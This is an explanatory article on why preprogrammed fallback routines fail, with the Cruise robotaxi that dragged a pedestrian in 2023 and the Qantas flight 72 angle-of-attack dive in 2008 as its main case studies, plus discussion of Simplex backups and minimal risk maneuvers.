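# Fixed fallback routines that fail in the emergencies they were written for

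## What is a fallback routine, and why is it hard to get right?

A fallback routine is a preprogrammed response that takes over when a system can no longer operate normally. A driverless car that loses a sensor pulls onto the shoulder and stops. An airliner's autopilot disconnects when its airspeed readings disagree, and the pilots fly by hand. An industrial robot cuts the power to its motors when someone opens the gate to its work area. Engineers write these responses long before anyone needs them, and many run only a few times in a machine's life, or never.

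Fallback routines are meant to limit harm, but in some well-documented accidents they added to it. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian beneath it, and in 2009, the crew of Air France 447 lost control of a flyable airliner minutes after its autopilot disconnected. In both cases, the designers had foreseen roughly that kind of emergency and written a response to it.

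### The four parts of a fallback

A fallback routine has four parts. The *trigger* is the condition, as the system measures it, that starts the routine. The *diagnosis* is the system's classification of what has gone wrong. The *fixed action* is the response that designers chose in advance for that diagnosis. The *final state* is the condition in which the action leaves the machine, and someone must later end it. The trigger is only a reading that usually accompanies an emergency, and either can occur without the other.

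In 2022, Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, staged a simple demonstration of its fallback on public roads. Its engineers used fault injection, which means deliberately feeding faults into a system to see how it responds. The trigger was the software registering these faults as sensor damage. For the diagnosis, Aurora says, the software rates the severity of a fault and its effect on safe driving, then selects a response, such as continuing at a lower speed or pulling over to the shoulder. The action in this case, Autonomous Vehicle International reported, was to switch on the hazard lights, slow down and pull over. The final state was a truck standing at the roadside. The demonstration illustrates the sequence well, but because Aurora's engineers picked the fault themselves, it provides little evidence of how the software would handle more difficult faults.

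Road-vehicle engineers use the term *operational design domain* for the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions an automated driving system is designed to handle, such as the streets of a single city or a dry motorway by day. When the system fails or the car reaches the edge of its domain, the car performs a *minimal risk maneuver*, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over. This maneuver should bring it to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state for when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, lists typical reasons for ending a trip this way, including mechanical breakdown and a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) pointed out that the term is ambiguous, since "minimal" is relative and what should count as a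 minimal risk condition is open to dispute.

In *remote assistance*, staff at a distance respond to requests from an automated vehicle without driving it continuously. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis requested a confirmation check before crossing junctions with dead traffic lights, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Remote driving differs in that a person far away steers and brakes in real time.

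The last of the four parts gets the least attention. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons a car might perform a minimal risk maneuver, from flash ice to a failed power supply, and then asked how the stopped car gets moving again. Under European Union rules, it may leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause is gone. An international standard for these maneuvers, ISO 23793-1, always requires human interaction before the car resumes. Kröger and Brettin found almost no other detail in the regulations or standards.

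They took five of the reasons and, in two brainstorming sessions, followed each through a tree of yes-or-no questions. Many branches ended with a remote operator sending a car back into traffic for a short distance, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, because leaving it where it stood was worse. The exercise shows that the person who ends a fallback has a hard decision to make, often relying mainly on the stranded car's own sensors for information, though it doesn't measure how often such cases occur.

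### Why designers fix the action in advance

The most obvious reason is time. A car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour covers about 30 metres every second, and a person who has to work out what is wrong before responding will need several seconds.

A second reason is that engineers can check simple code but often not complicated code. The computer scientist Lui Sha built a design principle on this, "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complex to verify. The other, bubble sort, is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but never add, alter or delete one. A checker then reads through the result once. If the items are out of order, or the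 fast program overruns its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and the longest it can take is the time limit plus one bubble sort.

With a moving machine there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct, so Sha tests whether the simple controller could still keep the machine stable afterward. A command *u*, given in state *x*, passes only if the state it leads to, *f(x, u)*, lies inside *R*, the set of states from which the simple controller can do this. The test rejects any command that might take the machine outside *R* and accepts all others without establishing that they are correct. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, and the component that watches the running system and decides when to switch to the backup is the *run-time monitor*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says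 the backup typically performs a simple halt or applies classical control techniques.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is elaborate and was new with that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can stabilise it. A *reversion* is an aircraft's automatic switch, because of a fault, to a simpler control mode with fewer protections.

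The argument for backups has grown stronger as neural networks have moved into vehicles and robots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex-style backups because neither design, testing nor formal verification can guarantee that a learning system will meet only the behaviours its builders anticipated. However, Sha's guarantee holds only "under a given fault model", meaning a list of the faults the designers considered. It does not cover faults missing from that list.

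Regulators also find a fixed action easier to deal with, because they can read what it does and sometimes test it in a staged scenario. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres per hour, requires a car to go directly to a minimal risk condition when it detects damage or misuse. In one of the regulation's listed tests, a person outside the car overrides it while it is moving.

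For driverless vehicles in general, the inspection is less direct. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global rules were adopted in June 2026. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, these rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety argument and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. They also give the manufacturer wide freedom over the fallback. According to a proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach its fallback state, but not how it gets there or what that state looks like. Possible examples include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. An inspector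 can therefore check that a fallback exists and matches its description, but must still judge whether it suits the road.

### What a fixed action costs

The designer of a fallback routine has to guess the circumstances in which it will run. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation that several of them ran earlier. A remotely driven car loses its radio link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line while another vehicle follows. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback was unsafe. Even for an action this simple and easy to check, safety depends on the distance to the vehicle behind, which the designer cannot know in advance.

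Brettin and colleagues conclude that a maneuver performed without any analysis of the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk maneuver. This is hard to dispute, but it weakens the case for a simple fallback, because analyzing the surroundings requires working sensors, some prediction of what other road users will do, and a way to compare risks. These are the parts of a driving system that engineers find hardest to verify, and the ones most likely to have failed when the fallback starts. Designers therefore have to compromise between a routine that can handle the situation and one simple enough to trust.

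Designers cannot foresee every emergency. One of Kröger and Brettin's three groups of reasons covers events that the design did not take into account. These include unimaginable events, foreseeable hazards that the designers left out, and hazards that they considered but that turn out stronger than they assumed.

The other problem is that fallback routines are rarely used. Engineers call each time a system needs its fallback a *demand*, and the chance that a safety function fails when needed its *probability of failure on demand*. Suppose that a routine fails on one demand in fifty and that each car faces one demand in ten years. A company with 100 cars would have ten demands a year and wait five years, on average, for the first failure. By then, the engineers who wrote the routine may have moved on, and other teams will have changed the software around it many times.

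Data from ordinary software support this. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used data-storage and data-processing systems. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the underlying fault in 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. Some of the handlers were empty, and some still contained a programmer's "TODO" note. Because the study sampled only failures, it can't show how often error handling works, and its findings may not apply to vehicles. They do suggest that programmers test error-handling code less carefully than the code that runs every day.

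An outage at Amazon in about 2001 shows how such a flaw can stay hidden. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, the engineer Jacob Gabrielson describes a feature that displayed shipping speeds beside products on the company's website. The database that held the speeds could not keep up with the traffic, so the team gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If its cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked for months, and a test that switched off one cache would have found nothing wrong. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which relied on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

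Gabrielson advises avoiding fallbacks almost entirely and working on making the main system more reliable instead. This can work for a website, because a page can do without a feature for an hour. But a truck that loses a sensor at speed has to do something, even if that is only to keep driving.

### Misfires, false activations and missing fallbacks

A *misfire* occurs when a real emergency of the kind the designers had in mind triggers a fallback routine, and the routine makes the outcome worse or fails to help. The Amazon outage was a misfire because the caches had in fact failed, and the prepared response turned a small loss into a large one.

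A *false activation* occurs when a fallback routine starts without the kind of emergency it was written for. The European parking rules anticipate one example. If a positioning error makes a car appear to have left its operational design domain, but the system then confirms that the car is still inside, the error does not justify a minimal risk condition and the trip may continue. False activations can also do harm, since a car that stops unnecessarily in a fast lane is an obstacle. The fault lies in the trigger, which engineers can work on with better sensors or a short delay before the routine starts, though a less sensitive trigger also reacts later to real emergencies or misses them. Adjusting the trigger may not help after a misfire, because the routine was right to start.

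Sometimes designers never build the fallback that a situation needs. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 of its automated driving systems because, according to the American road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026), the software might let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads. As an interim remedy, Waymo barred its cars from more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded road, in effect shrinking their operational design domain (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The case looks more like a missing fallback than a misfire, though slowing down was arguably a response that failed to help.

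In an example from Brettin and colleagues, a car's driving system cannot cope with a construction site, so a remote driver steers the car through, but the radio link fails halfway. The remote driver has lost control, and the car's own system is outside the conditions it was designed for and cannot carry out a proper minimal risk maneuver. Nobody has defined what the car should do then, so it might hit a worker or brake at full force in front of traffic.

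Misfires proper can arise in four ways:

- *Wrong diagnosis*: the system classifies one emergency as another and runs the response meant for the other.
- *Unsafe action*: the diagnosis is right, but the response does harm in that particular context, as hard braking can with a truck close behind.
- *Unready handover*: the routine passes control to a person who lacks the time or the information to take it.
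- *Lost resource*: the event that triggers the routine also removes something the routine needs, such as electrical power or a radio link.

A lost resource is a form of *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables both a system and its backup. Spare copies offer limited protection because two copies of the same program, given the same misleading input, will make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) observes that redundant computers remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, both of which are common in components that learn from data.

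The four can also overlap. At Amazon, each server's diagnosis was correct, and its action would have been harmless if no other server had taken it. But all the servers took it at once, which made it unsafe and used up the database capacity they all depended on.

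## Why did a robotaxi pull over with a pedestrian beneath it?

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. It moved again because of a fallback routine meant to take the car out of traffic after a collision. The next day Cruise staff briefed regulators without pointing out the dragging, and three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits.

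Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) made both reports public in a filing with a California regulator. The legal scholar Smith objected in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the technical analysis was heavily redacted, with even the number of cameras on the car removed. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) merged the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advised readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Even so, the times and speeds come largely from the car's own recordings, and several findings are damaging to Cruise, which paid for the reports.

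### The crash, second by second

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both set off across Market Street toward a crosswalk on the far side. A pedestrian stepped into that crosswalk against the signal, passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. The impact threw her over the Nissan's hood and roof and into the robotaxi's path.

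| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
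| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a second fallback | not published |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | 0 |

It is debatable whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking the instant she landed in its lane to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical, noting that the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane because its software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

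There is no such disagreement about what came next. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's collision detection subsystem had to detect collisions and choose the car's response. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop where it was. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what else was involved in the collision, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

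According to Exponent, the subsystem registered a collision when the combined sensor signals crossed a threshold. It classified the struck object as a "vulnerable road user", meaning a person outside a vehicle, or as a motor vehicle or other large object. It treated anything it could not identify as a vulnerable road user. It then estimated whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right. It used these and other variables to estimate the severity, ranked by the likelihood of injury, and the severity determined the maneuver.

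The subsystem recorded a side impact, which counted as less severe than a frontal one and led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car drives to the edge of the road and stops. In this crash, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

The software had also stopped identifying the object as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this didn't affect the decision to pull over, because the subsystem treated every unidentified object as a person. The published reports don't explain why the rules allowed the car to keep driving after a side impact with a person. Presumably the designers reasoned that someone who hits the side of a car falls beside it, not under it.

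The side-impact error occurred because the subsystem located collisions using the software's tracking of objects just before impact, and that tracking had broken down. The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, but within a second of the Nissan hitting her, it began to lose track of her intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi struck her.

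By then she was lying so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidars, the laser sensors the subsystem relied on for tracking. They detected only one raised leg, bent up and out toward the next lane, so the subsystem wrongly placed her at the side of the car.

Other data in the same system indicated a frontal impact. The car had started braking a quarter of a second before impact because its software detected that the space directly ahead was occupied. But the subsystem relied on object tracks, and the software had no accurate track for whatever filled that space.

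With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed where it stopped, despite the wrong diagnosis and the wrong maneuver. It was between the Nissan on its left and a bicycle lane on its right, so it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off to find another. In a public statement, Cruise acknowledged both the wrong diagnosis and the map error but called the map a contributing factor, not a leading cause. Koopman regards map errors as inevitable and argues that the decision to move after a collision has to be safe despite them.

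Exponent found no sensor, computer or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so a fallback built around a list of component faults would not have covered it.

### The signs that someone was under the car

The car's sensors recorded a good deal of evidence that it was dragging a person. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her. At 3.8 seconds the traction control, which limits wheelspin, activated because her body was resisting the car's motion. According to interview notes that Quinn Emanuel cites, a remote assistance operator who received the car's video and sound recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps".

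Koopman puts more weight on what happened a few seconds earlier. The software tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet from the robotaxi, and then it lost her. Someone who disappears from tracking in those circumstances is almost certainly still nearby, but the robotaxi behaved as if she no longer existed.

Together, within seconds of a collision, these signals are hard to explain without a body under the car, though most have innocent explanations individually. Anti-lock brakes activate on wet leaves, and wheels spin on ice. Despite the signals, the car kept pulling over until a problem with its wheels stopped it.

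A second fallback, written for a different problem, ended the dragging. Cruise's cars monitored their own components and ranked malfunctions in five "degraded states", from a minor fault that could wait until the end of the day to a total loss of the main driving system. The left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, and the mismatch accumulated until, at 5.8 seconds, the car entered a degraded state that required it to stop. Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, writes that the car had flagged a failed wheel speed sensor because one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg.

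The sensor was working, but the car wrongly detected a fault in it and stopped. This happened to be what the pedestrian needed, because pulling over was the wrong response. Without the false detection, the car could have kept looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet (30 metres) or one full block, according to Quinn Emanuel.

The second fallback was also slow. Exponent calls it an "immediate stop", but Koopman notes that Cruise described the state involved as "gradually slowing to a stop", which fits the timeline better. The car took another three seconds to come to rest. Since it never exceeded 7.7 mph during the dragging, its average deceleration over those three seconds was at most 0.12 g, about a quarter of its deceleration in the first stop.

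### Should a car move after a collision?

Exponent identified the side-impact error as the root cause, which suggests that a better collision detector would have solved the problem. Koopman objects to the rule itself, arguing that a car should not move again on its own after striking an unidentified object that its software presumes may be a person, wherever the impact was.

Pulling over after a minor collision can be reasonable. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, and it holds up buses and fire engines. Human drivers routinely pull over in the same situation. Cruise told regulators that its post-collision maneuver was meant to minimize "safety risks and other disruption", and in most minor collisions it would have done so.

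Cruise had another reason to keep its cars out of the way. In August 2023 a long line of its robotaxis stopped and clogged streets in the city's North Beach district, and the city had objected to robotaxis obstructing emergency crews. Koopman suggests that such criticism may have pushed designers toward a car that moves without waiting for help. This is conjecture, and the dates only partly support it. The software that Cruise later recalled goes back to October 2021, so the complaints of summer 2023 cannot explain why the company built the pullover, though they could well have discouraged it from removing the feature.

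Koopman proposes that the car wait briefly for remote assistance, even under public pressure to keep traffic moving. Conditions around a car after a collision vary too much for a fixed response, and its sensors have the most trouble detecting people who are very close to the car or under it. Koopman argues that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the vehicle.

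On 2 October the wait for remote assistance might have been short. By Koopman's timeline, staff at Cruise's remote assistance center in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, roughly three seconds after it first stopped. By then it was already pulling over. The records conflict on this point, though. In a message the next morning, which Luu transcribes, Cruise's chief operating officer wrote that the car had moved before remote assistance connected.

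It is also uncertain what the staff would have done with the extra time. The first clip they received lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. Cruise's incident team initially rated the crash as minor, apparently because of what remote assistance had told them. An operator who thought the collision was minor might have approved the pullover. The benefit of waiting therefore depends on how well the operator understands the scene, unless the car has a standing instruction to stay put until someone has confirmed that the space around and beneath it is clear. That instruction would have protected the pedestrian even if nobody in Arizona had answered.

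A near miss in May 2025 involved a similar weakness at another company, Zoox. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), someone on an e-scooter ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that when its vehicles were stopped or barely moving, the software could lose track of a person lying next to them, and it recalled 270 vehicles. Zoox also described a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff for closer review, which is part of what Koopman wants, though the alert does not itself keep the car stopped.

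Koopman has the stronger argument on a city street with a 25 mph limit, like the one in San Francisco. Waiting blocks a lane for a few seconds or minutes, while moving at the wrong time can maim someone. The choice is less clear on a motorway, where a stationary car in a fast lane is in much greater danger of being hit from behind and there are few pedestrians who could be trapped under it.

### "Insane hypothetical"

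In discussions after the crash, Koopman notes, Cruise's staff called the sequence of events "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Notes for a meeting with federal regulators included the argument that nobody could reasonably expect the Nissan to hit the pedestrian and flip her into the robotaxi's lane. When engineers asked about grounding the fleet until they had fixed how the cars detected people near or under them, the chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it. According to Quinn Emanuel, the chief executive called the crash an "edge case".

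These remarks came from people defending their company and don't show what the designers had considered when they wrote the routine, but they illustrate a common way of misjudging a risk. The full sequence of events was very improbable: the pedestrian had to cross against the light, pause in the wrong lane, survive being thrown over one car and land in front of another at the right moment. But the pullover could go wrong with anyone low on the ground in the car's path, including someone who had tripped at a crossing or fallen off a bicycle. Cruise's own description of the defect is equally general and doesn't mention a second vehicle.

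So designers who ask whether a particular chain of events is realistic can honestly answer no and still miss the danger. It is more useful to ask how many ways a person could end up under the car, which is closer to how a formal hazard analysis proceeds. Koopman similarly concludes that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

After about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven a little over five million miles. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was between 5 and 39 percent, so it was not wildly improbable.

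The expected number of such collisions also grows with the size of the fleet. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, could expect between one every two years and five every year. This tenfold range shows how imprecisely Cruise could estimate the frequency, even after the crash.

### What the recall changed

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless vehicles. The recall, number 23E-086, covered only the risk that a car would try to pull over after certain collisions when it should have remained stationary. Cruise's remedy was to update the collision detection subsystem, and it stated that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The filing lists no change to how the car tracked pedestrians before a collision or how early it braked for them, and it does not mention the map.

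Cruise did not publish the new rule, so the disagreement between Exponent and Koopman remains unsettled. Two different changes could explain why the updated car stayed still in a replay of the crash. The update may have made the car stay put after any collision with a possible person, which would address Koopman's objection. Or it may only have made the subsystem better at telling a frontal impact from a side impact when someone is lying on the ground, in which case another wrong diagnosis could make a car drive off again.

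The federal investigation of Cruise closed in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers 2,759 reports, identified by Cruise, about how its cars avoided pedestrians and behaved after collisions. Five of the incidents were collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and in all five the car had taken avoiding action. Five collisions are too few to show how the old routine usually performed after a car hit someone. The new routine will have no such record, because by the time the investigation closed, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving software was in use on public roads.

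## How can the routine for a faulty sensor make things worse?

The Cruise robotaxi made its final stop only because its software wrongly concluded that a wheel speed sensor had failed. Aircraft engineers have worked for decades on when to disbelieve a sensor, because an airliner cannot stop in flight while someone checks. They usually install three of each important sensor and have computers compare the readings. The computers' response to a disagreement is a fallback routine, even if it lasts only a second. On a Qantas flight in 2008, one of these routines let a false reading through, and the aircraft pitched down so abruptly that passengers hit the ceiling.

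### Voting between three sensors

With a single sensor, a computer has little to check a reading against. With two, it can detect a disagreement but can't identify which reading is wrong. With three, it can use the two that agree.

The simplest way to do this is to use the median, or middle value. If three sensors read 2.1, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees, the average is 18.3, which is far from the true temperature, but the median is 2.3. It would still be 2.3 if the faulty sensor read 500. Computers usually also exclude a sensor that disagrees with the others for too long, so that its readings can't affect the result if another sensor fails. Voting fails when two sensors go wrong in the same way, because they then outvote the working one.

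The Airbus A330 has three data units (air data inertial reference units), each connected to its own sensors. The units send airspeed, altitude and about 90 other values to the flight control computers, including the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, which means it loses much of its lift. To prevent this, the computers push the nose down when the angle gets too high, whatever the pilot is doing with the stick.

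The computers used the median for most values, but not for angle of attack, because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be off by a similar amount, and the median is then one of their readings, even if sensor 1 is closest to the truth. Airbus therefore had the computers average sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and use sensor 3 only for comparison. This gave up the median's main advantage, which is that it excludes a single wild reading. Half of a wild reading's error carries into a two-sensor average, so the computers needed another way to keep wild readings out.

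### How Qantas 72's computers accepted a false reading

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 with 315 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet (11,300 metres) from Singapore to Perth when data unit 1 began to mix brief, wildly wrong values, called spikes, into its output. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years, and its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), concluded that the unit was probably attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another. The investigators never established what started this. The unit marked most of its faulty motion data as invalid, but it sent out the angle-of-attack spikes as valid.

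Airbus had planned for a unit that sends wrong data without warning. According to the ATSB, the computers compared the three angles 25 times a second. If angle 1 or angle 2 differed from the median by more than a set amount, two timers started.

- *Rejection*: if the angle was still wrong after 1 second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- *Memory*: for 1.2 seconds, the computers used the last good value in place of the current readings. They then took one fresh average of angles 1 and 2, without comparing it with anything, and went back to normal.

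The two times allow for a fault that lasts and for a single brief one, but not for a unit that goes wrong, recovers and then goes wrong again. If the fault lasted, the computers would reject the unit 0.2 seconds before the remembered value expired and use angle 3 instead. If the fault was brief, it would be over before the value expired. Either way, the fresh reading at 1.2 seconds should be sound.

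The table shows the angles during the first dive, taken from the ATSB's reconstruction. The times 0.5 and 1.1 are illustrative, because the flight recorder sampled the angle only once a second. Data units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout.

| Seconds after the first spike begins | Angle from unit 1 | Angle from unit 2 | Angle the computers use | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averages angles 1 and 2 |
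| 0 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, remembered | Starts both timers |
| 0.5 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, remembered | Cancels the rejection timer |
| 1.1 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, remembered | Restarts the rejection timer |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | Accepts the fresh average unchecked |
| 1.6 | 2.3° | 2.3° | falling from 26° | Lowers the value gradually |

At 1.2 seconds, the memory had just expired and the second spike had not lasted long enough for the rejection timer to catch it. The computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and got about 26 degrees, which in cruise would mean that the aircraft was deep in a stall.

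Another safeguard, a rate limit, then prolonged the error. It normally restricts how fast the angle can change, so that one bad reading cannot move it far. The limit did not apply to the fresh average, which jumped straight to 26 degrees, but it did apply afterwards, so the value could fall only slowly once the spike ended. In Airbus's simulations, a false average lasting about 0.4 seconds reproduced the dive and kept the nose-down command active for about 1.8 seconds.

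The false angle triggered two protections. One, which guards against stalls, moved the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail) by 4 degrees. The other, which corrects the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, added 6 degrees. The captain pulled back on the stick within about a second, but this had no effect until the protections' command ended. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 690 feet (210 metres). For a moment, unbelted people near the middle of the cabin were pulled toward the ceiling with a force of about 80 percent of their normal weight. The force was stronger at the back.

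At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened, and the dive threw almost everyone who was unrestrained against the ceiling.

A larger error would have done less harm. If the computers' value had gone above 30 degrees, they would have switched to a simpler control mode without the stall protection, and the elevators would have moved by only 6 degrees. Because the other angle was 2.3 degrees, that would have taken a spike of more than 57.7 degrees. The actual spike was smaller, so both protections stayed on and reacted to it.

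Less than three minutes after the first dive, a more complicated series of at least four spikes caused a second, milder dive. After that, the computers did revert to the simpler mode, which the ATSB says limited the potential for further dives as steep as the first. Each computer does its calculations on two channels that sample the data at slightly different moments. The spikes made the channels disagree, and the computers registered this as faults in themselves. They reverted as a result, so a mistaken fault detection reduced the danger, as in the Cruise crash.

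Qantas 72 was a misfire, because a data unit had gone wrong and the memory routine was written to deal with that fault. The routine triggered correctly and worked for the first 1.2 seconds. It failed in its final state, when it returned control to normal operation without checking that this was safe.

The routine worked most of the time. The flight recorder alone captured more than 40 false angles that day, and only two bursts of spikes moved the aircraft. In September 2006, the same data unit on the same aircraft had produced spikes for about half an hour, until the crew switched off its air data, with no reported effect on the flight path. A reviewer could reasonably have counted that flight as evidence that the routine worked.

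The crew of Qantas 72 could have prevented the first dive only by doing the same thing within two minutes. In that time the autopilot disconnected, and at least ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings sounded, although an aircraft can hardly fly too slowly and too fast at once. The crew got no message that unit 1's air data was faulty, and the ATSB concluded that it was not reasonable to expect them to work this out.

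### What the checks in 1991 and 1992 missed

Airbus first planned to reuse the algorithm from the A320, which had no remembered value. On a test flight of the A340, the A330's four-engined counterpart, in December 1991, angles 2 and 3 were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was right. To fix this, Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the memory routine, which introduced the flaw.

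According to Airbus, the aircraft could rely on an old angle for at most 1.2 seconds while maneuvering. The computers were therefore designed to take in a fresh value before they could use a stored one again.

The redesigned algorithm went through peer review, a safety assessment, simulation and testing. The assessment of the flight control system ran to more than 2,000 pages and included the hazard that injured people in 2008, a nose-down command that "cannot be counteracted by the crew". The analysts found one way this could happen, if two data units sent wrong angles at the same time, and calculated its probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus told the ATSB that it had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that no single unit's failure could defeat the algorithm.

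Airbus's analysts started from the bad outcome, as the Cruise crash suggests designers should, but they missed one of the ways it could happen.

Airbus depended partly on the data unit's manufacturer for a list of the ways it could fail, and that list did not include repeated spikes marked as valid. Airbus knew from its own experience that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. The formal requirement covered only acceptable behavior if one angle ran away, meaning that it kept rising or falling.

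Testing could not make up for this, because engineers chose the tests from the same list of expected faults. They checked that the new algorithm handled the situation from the 1991 test flight and still passed the earlier tests. The ATSB considered it unrealistic to expect a test with spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless someone already suspected a problem. Regulators were unlikely to notice the problem either. Europe's aviation safety agency told the investigators that an authority would not normally look closely at such a change.

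The ATSB thought the engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically testing the algorithm with every type of input in each of its modes, especially during transitions between modes. It accepted that such testing would be hard for a whole flight control system, but thought it was easier to justify for a small change to a safety-critical part.

The algorithm compared the angles every 40 milliseconds. At that resolution, two spikes of up to a second each, separated by up to 1.2 seconds, can be combined in fewer than 20,000 ways by a rough count. A simulation of the algorithm alone could have tested them all. Testers would have had to think of trying two spikes instead of one, but they would not have had to guess the interval that caused the failure. After nearly 20 years, the investigators could not determine how much of this kind of checking Airbus had done.

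Eight days after the accident, Airbus first responded by giving crews a procedure: if a data unit reported a fault in its motion data, they were to switch off its air data. When the same failure occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data within 28 seconds and the plane did not dive.

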